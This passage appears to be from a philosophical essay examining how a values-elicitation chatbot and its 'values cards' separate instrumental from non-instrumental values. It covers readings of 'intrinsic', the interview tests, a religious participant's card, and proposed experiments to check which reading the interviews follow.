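Greenberg knows people who think it would be horrible for them to die instantly and painlessly, and others who would mind only the effect on those they left behind. He concludes that some people value a long life for its own sake. But Edelman doubted that this was a difference in values as he uses the word, because he looks for choices that people find meaningful to make, such as the choice to be honest or courageous. So a person can apparently want something for its own sake without it being a value in Edelman's sense.

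Janet, who takes a soul-crushing job to feed her children, is a similar case. Edelman counts "trying desperately to feed her family" as an instrumental policy. Looking for any job that pays is a means, but Janet presumably wants her children to be fed for their sake, and their welfare is a clear example of an end.

Edelman gets this result because he classifies what people attend to, not the outcomes they want. If someone attends to a thing in order to bring about or maintain some state of the world, Edelman treats that as a sign of an instrumental policy, no matter how much the person cares about that state for its own sake. On one of the accounts of final value that Tucker describes, ends are goals, and people can aim only at states of affairs. Edelman's tests tend to exclude the states of affairs that this account counts as ends.

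### Valuable because of intrinsic properties

Klingefjord and his co-authors say that a value involves something the chooser finds "intrinsically" beautiful, good or true. If they meant this in Moore's sense, the thing's value would have to depend only on its intrinsic properties.

Their examples count against this. In the restaurant case, the qualifying criterion is intimacy, a relation between two friends. Even the word "true" is awkward for a follower of Moore, since whether a belief is true usually depends on the world outside it.

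The method also has participants judge one value wiser than another only for a particular context, such as advising someone in distress, whereas Moore's intrinsic value stays the same in all circumstances. This is weaker evidence, because the context might affect only which value should guide a choice. A doctor can think humour is good in itself and still avoid it when she delivers a diagnosis.

The interview questions are better evidence of which distinction the method draws. To find out whether someone considers a thing intrinsically valuable in Moore's sense, the chatbot would have to ask whether an exact copy would be just as valuable, or whether the thing would still be good if nothing else existed. Neither Edelman's tests nor the interview strategies in the 2024 paper include such a question. Klingefjord and his co-authors seem to follow the older usage, in which "intrinsic" is the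 opposite of "instrumental".

### Part of living well

This reading is explicit in the 2024 definition, which describes a constitutive attentional policy as one that the person considers part of living well. Edelman also relied on it in the podcast interview, where he said that the things we call intrinsic values are part of a good life, while money is usually "a way to a good life".

He added that the contrast is "a bit of a spectrum" and placed having a spouse somewhere in the middle. On his account, people value a whole set of ways of relating and connecting, and a life partner is the best way to get them all. Many married people would object that they value their husband or wife themselves, and wouldn't accept the same ways of relating from a group of friends instead. A values card can't record that objection because it lists criteria, not people.

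"Not merely instrumental" and "part of living well" can pick out different criteria, though Klingefjord and his co-authors write as if they pick out the same ones. Suppose an old man wants his recordings of local folk songs to survive him, for the sake of the songs. He has to keep checking the archive for damp, which he regards as a chore and no part of living well. He values the recordings' survival for its own sake, but nothing he attends to in protecting them would qualify for a card.

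Some cases go the other way. A woman might say that regular check-ups are part of any sensible life, though she cares about them only because they catch diseases early. Edelman could answer that her judgement is instrumental, because he describes a constitutive judgement as a "part-whole claim", not a claim about cause and effect. To make a constitutive judgement, she would have to think that a life without check-ups was worse even if she never fell ill.

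A person need not value even a real part for its own sake. A host may think small talk is part of any good party and still see no point in it otherwise. The 2024 definition would need to add, as Mill did, that people desire the parts for their own sake.

This reading has the best support of the four because it appears in Edelman's 2021 paper and in both later ones. It concerns how people value things, so it belongs with the columns of Korsgaard's grid, not the rows, which concern the source of a thing's goodness. It is close to her distinction between ends and means but leaves out ends outside the person's own way of living.

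### Benefits the person no longer tracks

In the early draft from Values-Based Data Science & Design, Edelman replaced the distinction between instrumental and intrinsic values with one between focused and diffuse benefits. The idea still appears in the *VET Interview Worksheet*, a form for interviewing people by hand, where one of the final checks is whether the answer is "really a value (diffuse-benefit)".

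The notes to *Values, Preferences, & Meaning*, from Values-Based Data Science & Design, explain why Edelman expects the benefits to be diffuse. He imagines a thousand attentional policies that reinforce one another, some for talking about feelings and others for gardening or planning projects. Someone who adopts another policy gets more out of those she already has, so she notices benefits in many parts of her life and senses that there are more to find. Edelman was still using this picture in 2024, when he told Greenberg that we use "intrinsic values" to mean "a dense core of mutually reinforcing ways of life".

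However, a policy that is good because of its diffuse benefits is still good because of its effects. If patience were good only because it made people more honest, and honesty only because it made them more patient, the explanation would be circular. At least one policy in the set must be good for some other reason, or the life the policies make up must be good as a whole.

Edelman can choose the second option, because his 2021 paper treats the benefits of honesty as evidence that honesty belongs in a good friendship. On this option, diffuse benefits are only a sign that something is part of living well.

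They are not a very reliable sign. Imagine a man who goes to bed early. He catches fewer colds, is more patient with his children and plays better chess, and he stopped keeping track of the improvements long ago. But if a pill had the same effects, he would happily stay up. Money is an even clearer example, since it has more uses than anyone could list. Edelman might exclude money because people keep count of it, but its benefits are at least as diffuse as those of honesty.

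The 2024 definition doesn't mention diffuse benefits, and none of the interview strategies in that paper involves counting them. So this reading explains the method's origins better than it explains the chatbot's instructions.

### What each of Edelman's tests detects

Edelman asks people to imagine that their reasons no longer apply, but his examples remove those reasons in different ways. The driver imagines that she would crash whether or not she watched the road, so watching is futile. The honest woman imagines that she could "magically get the same benefits" without opening up to her friends, so honesty is unnecessary.

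The difference matters for things that people value for their own sake, but only while they are useful. Suppose Leo cooks with a frying pan he inherited from his grandmother. He would throw it away if it cracked, so an interviewer who asked him to imagine that it no longer worked would conclude that he valued it only as a means. But if a neighbour offered to bring him equally good dinners every night, he would still want to cook with his grandmother's pan. Imagining that a thing is no longer useful tests whether the person values it unconditionally. To test whether they value it for its own sake, it is better to imagine that they could get its benefits in some other way.

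A person can also pass the test without having any such value, because the interviewer can take away only the benefits that the person has named. Someone who would keep a policy after losing every benefit she mentioned may have overlooked another, just as the students in Bond and colleagues' study overlooked many of their own objectives.

The *VET Interview Worksheet* asks the easier question of whether the person would still live this way if "any single benefit" disappeared. Most people would keep their phones if only the maps or only the camera stopped working, but they would have no use for a phone that did nothing.

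The question about clones detects whether people care about doing a thing themselves. A father who checks his daughter's inhaler before school might gladly leave the job to a reliable machine, and his answer correctly shows that checking is a means. But he would give the same answer if the criterion were "what will keep her healthy?", because he doesn't mind who keeps her healthy as long as somebody does. The test would then reject her health, which he wants for her own sake.

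Edelman could reply that a good interviewer would then ask why the inhaler matters and arrive at a card about caring for one's children. This would work for many parents. But the card would still record the father's caring rather than his daughter's health, and a father can desperately want his child to be well without wanting to be the one who looks after her.

The clone question can also fail to screen out a mere means. A man who runs only to avoid a heart attack wouldn't send a clone, because the clone would get the exercise. Edelman's other version of the question, about automating the result, would screen out this case, since the runner would prefer a pill that had the same effect.

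The question about divided attention mainly detects whether an activity needs feedback. In the notes to *Values, Preferences, & Meaning*, Edelman points out that a driver concentrates harder in heavy rain because she is in more danger, and he thinks such adjustment is impossible when benefits are diffuse. That seems wrong, since a woman who values listening may listen harder when her sister is in tears, and a teacher who loves explaining watches her pupils' faces to see whether they understand. And people fasten their seat belts purely as a means to safety, without monitoring anything.

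Asking all the questions would catch many of these errors, because the early sleeper and the runner would both take the pill. But if a criterion had to pass every test, the teacher's love of explaining would fail because she watches for results. If one pass were enough, the runner would still get a card about running.

### Six criteria

The table applies three of the tests to six criteria. The answers depend on who gives them, so the nurse here is one who wants to avoid hurting patients and also thinks that checking doses is part of good nursing. The pan in the table is Leo's. The last criterion is a line from a values card that Klingefjord and his co-authors print in full.

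| Criterion | Would the person drop it if the benefits came some other way? | Would a clone do? | Does the person watch for a result? | Does the person value it for its own sake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a restaurant is open | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Intimacy with a friend | No | No | No | Yes |
| Watching the road | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, though the driver may value her passengers' safety for its own sake |
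| Checking a patient's dose | Perhaps not, because she thinks good nurses check | No | Yes | Perhaps, and she values the patient's safety for its own sake |
| Using an inherited pan | No, though he would if it cracked | No | Yes, because he watches the food | Yes, while it is useful |
| "Consequences of not adhering to religious beliefs" | It depends on what the consequences are | No, because nobody else can obey for her | Yes | Unclear |

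The tests agree about the restaurant's opening hours and intimacy, the two criteria that the 2024 paper uses to explain the filter. They also agree about watching the road, but a driver's card would then leave out what she cares about, the safety of her passengers. The tests conflict in the cases of the nurse and Leo.

The four readings divide the list differently. Intimacy is the only clear case of a policy whose benefits nobody tracks. If the question is what is part of living well, the pan also counts, and the nurse's checks probably do too. Neither intimacy nor the pan qualifies on Moore's definition, because intimacy takes two people and Leo's pan matters to him because of who owned it.

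### The "Religious Adherence" card

Klingefjord and colleagues print the whole conversation behind the card that includes the line about consequences. The participant was answering the question about the Christian girl considering an abortion. She first wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want and that an abortion would be murder. The researchers' software rated her answer the most ideological of all the answers to that question.

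The card's summary is that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. It lists four things to attend to: situations in which those beliefs guide decisions, feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that fit the beliefs, and the consequences of not adhering to them.

The line about consequences looks instrumental. If the participant fears punishment after death, obedience is her way of avoiding it. But she might mean that disobedience would separate her from God, which would be closer to the claim that faithfulness is part of a relationship with God, just as honesty may be part of a friendship.

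We can't tell from the transcript which she meant, because she never talks about the consequences of disobeying. She describes a time at college when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, and says she "did not fully consider the full outcome of my actions". The chatbot summarises this as reflecting on outcomes. The idea that these are outcomes of *not adhering to religious beliefs* first appears on the card.

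The chatbot also never asks whether she would still attend to these things if they brought no benefits, or whether she values adherence for its own sake. It does ask about benefits, namely whether consulting the Bible makes her more confident and more aligned with her values. Its instructions were to check that the policies were not merely instrumental, so it either checked without asking her or didn't check. A single transcript can't show how often that happened.

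The card had less influence on the final graph than it might have, because another card, "Faith-anchored personal growth", won in the part of the graph that deals with religion. Under that card, ChatGPT should consider the user's own relationship with their faith and their conscience. So a later stage of the method can limit the damage from a doubtful criterion that was accepted earlier. But participants in that stage judge whether a person who moved from one value to another became wiser, and they aren't asked which lines on a card are instrumental.

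The stories they read can even treat a value as a means. In the one about discipline and curiosity, the character's underlying reason for instilling discipline was to foster achievement and personal growth. If the character had valued discipline for its own sake, the fact that curiosity was more effective would have been no reason to give up discipline. Klingefjord and his co-authors would say the character has learned what was really important about discipline, which is what they mean by becoming wiser. They may be right, but then growth was what mattered all along, and the filter let through a card about a means to it.

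### What an AI guided by the cards would gain or lose

Klingefjord and his co-authors suggest several ways to train a model on a moral graph. In one, developers identify the context of a conversation, look up the highest-ranked value for that context, and have people or another model rate how well each response fits that value's card. This stage would not reward a criterion that appears on no card, although the model might have learned it elsewhere.

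If the cards contained everything people value for its own sake, they would include outcomes such as a child's health. They would also help a model avoid treating a means as the goal. A father who asks how to make his son do his homework may care about homework only because he wants the boy to have a good life. A model with this information could suggest a less miserable way to help the boy have one. The 2024 paper expresses a similar hope, that models will be less likely to pursue a poor substitute for what people care about. However, the model would have to learn the means from another source.

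Moore's reading would be much worse. An assistant helping Leo clear out his kitchen would have no reason to keep his grandmother's pan instead of an identical one from a shop. Developers could try to restore the value of friendships, promises and heirlooms by describing each as part of some larger state of affairs, but they couldn't learn from the interview which one. Values would never change with context on this reading, though, which would make the model's behaviour easier to predict.

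If the cards recorded what people regard as part of living well, a model could learn to leave people the things they want to do themselves. It might help a man write his wedding speech even though it could easily write the whole speech for him. Edelman and colleagues give the example of an assistant that is asked about health and infers that the user means "vitality and joy" and not "longevity optimization". That would be an improvement for someone who would hate to give up every pleasure for a few more months, but Greenberg's friends who dread death would get advice better suited to someone else. A model trained this way could also be good at encouraging a nurse to be attentive but receive no reward for getting the dose right.

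Cards about habits with untracked benefits would favour policies that have helped people in many situations, and such policies might also work well in situations that nobody foresaw. But the people who supplied the policies would have stopped checking whether they worked. A woman who is honest with her friends can fairly safely stop checking, since she would notice if they began to avoid her. A model that gives the same kind of advice to millions of people may never receive information about what happens to them, so its developers would have to watch for harm.

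It isn't clear how large these effects would be. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) compares models trained on two sets of principles that different methods had produced. Their benchmark scores differed little, but one of the models consistently put more emphasis on ethics, safety and non-discrimination. The experiment didn't test different meanings of "instrumental", but its result suggests that developers who changed the filter and looked only at benchmark scores could miss a change in how the model behaved.

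### In defence of a rough filter

The best defence of the method is that it doesn't need a theory of value. A chatbot can leave out a restaurant's opening hours without settling the dispute between Moore and Korsgaard, just as a librarian can shelve novels apart from histories without a theory of fiction. Meaning Labs also describes the chatbot's task in practical terms, as finding the real values at stake in people's choices.

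The word "merely" also makes the filter more lenient than some objectors assume. The notes to *Values, Preferences, & Meaning* mention someone who goes into a salary negotiation wanting a particular result but also wanting to be courageous or fair-minded. The chatbot can drop the result and keep the courage. A useful criterion should stay if the person also cherishes it. This leniency is sensible because a means that gets onto a card still has to compete with other cards, whereas an end that the chatbot discards is lost.

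This is a good defence for the easy cases, which may be most of them. But a librarian still needs a rule for half-invented memoirs, and the filter needs one for wealth, health and long life. Klingefjord and his co-authors also don't use "merely" consistently, since one of their tables describes values as "non-instrumental choice criteria". Taken literally, that phrase would exclude intimacy, because intimacy helps the two friends reconnect.

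Participants can edit their cards, which gives them some protection, but not against losing a criterion without noticing. Editing didn't go smoothly for the woman with the "Religious Adherence" card, who said three times that it should apply only to Christians. The chatbot replied that the card was about her own values and would not guide everyone's conversations, and the transcript ends without a revised version. The designers may have had good reason to refuse, since she didn't want ChatGPT to encourage Muslims or Buddhists in their faiths, but the card still left out a condition she had insisted on.

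### How to find out which reading the interviews follow

Researchers could send actors through the interview with scripts that differ in a single fact. In one pair of scripts, two fathers check their daughters' inhalers and want the girls to be healthy for their own sake. The first thinks checking is part of being a good father, while the second would gladly leave it to a machine. If the chatbot kept both men's concern for their daughters' health, it would be selecting what they value for its own sake. If it kept only the first man's, it would be selecting what they regard as part of living well.

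Comparing two men who go to bed early could test for untracked benefits. Both would take a pill instead, but one wants only to avoid headaches, while the other has dozens of reasons that he no longer keeps track of. A chatbot that kept only the second man's habit would be responding to how diffuse the benefits were. A test for Moore's reading could compare an actor who loves a pan because it was his grandmother's with another who loves a similar pan for its weight and colour and says that any exact copy would be just as good. Only the second actor's pan could pass if the chatbot were looking for intrinsic value.

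The actors should reveal the deciding fact only if the chatbot asks about it, so that the researchers can also see whether it asks the right questions. The researchers would need to run each script many times, because a language model can respond differently to the same words. People who hadn't seen the scripts would then judge whether the criterion was on the card.

Since the project's code is public, researchers could also write four versions of the instruction to check for merely instrumental policies, one for each reading, and run the same scripts with each version and with the instruction deleted. If the cards came out much the same every time, that would suggest the instruction has little effect, whatever its designers meant by it. That result seems possible because, in the "Religious Adherence" interview, the chatbot arrived at a card without asking anything that would distinguish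 the four readings.
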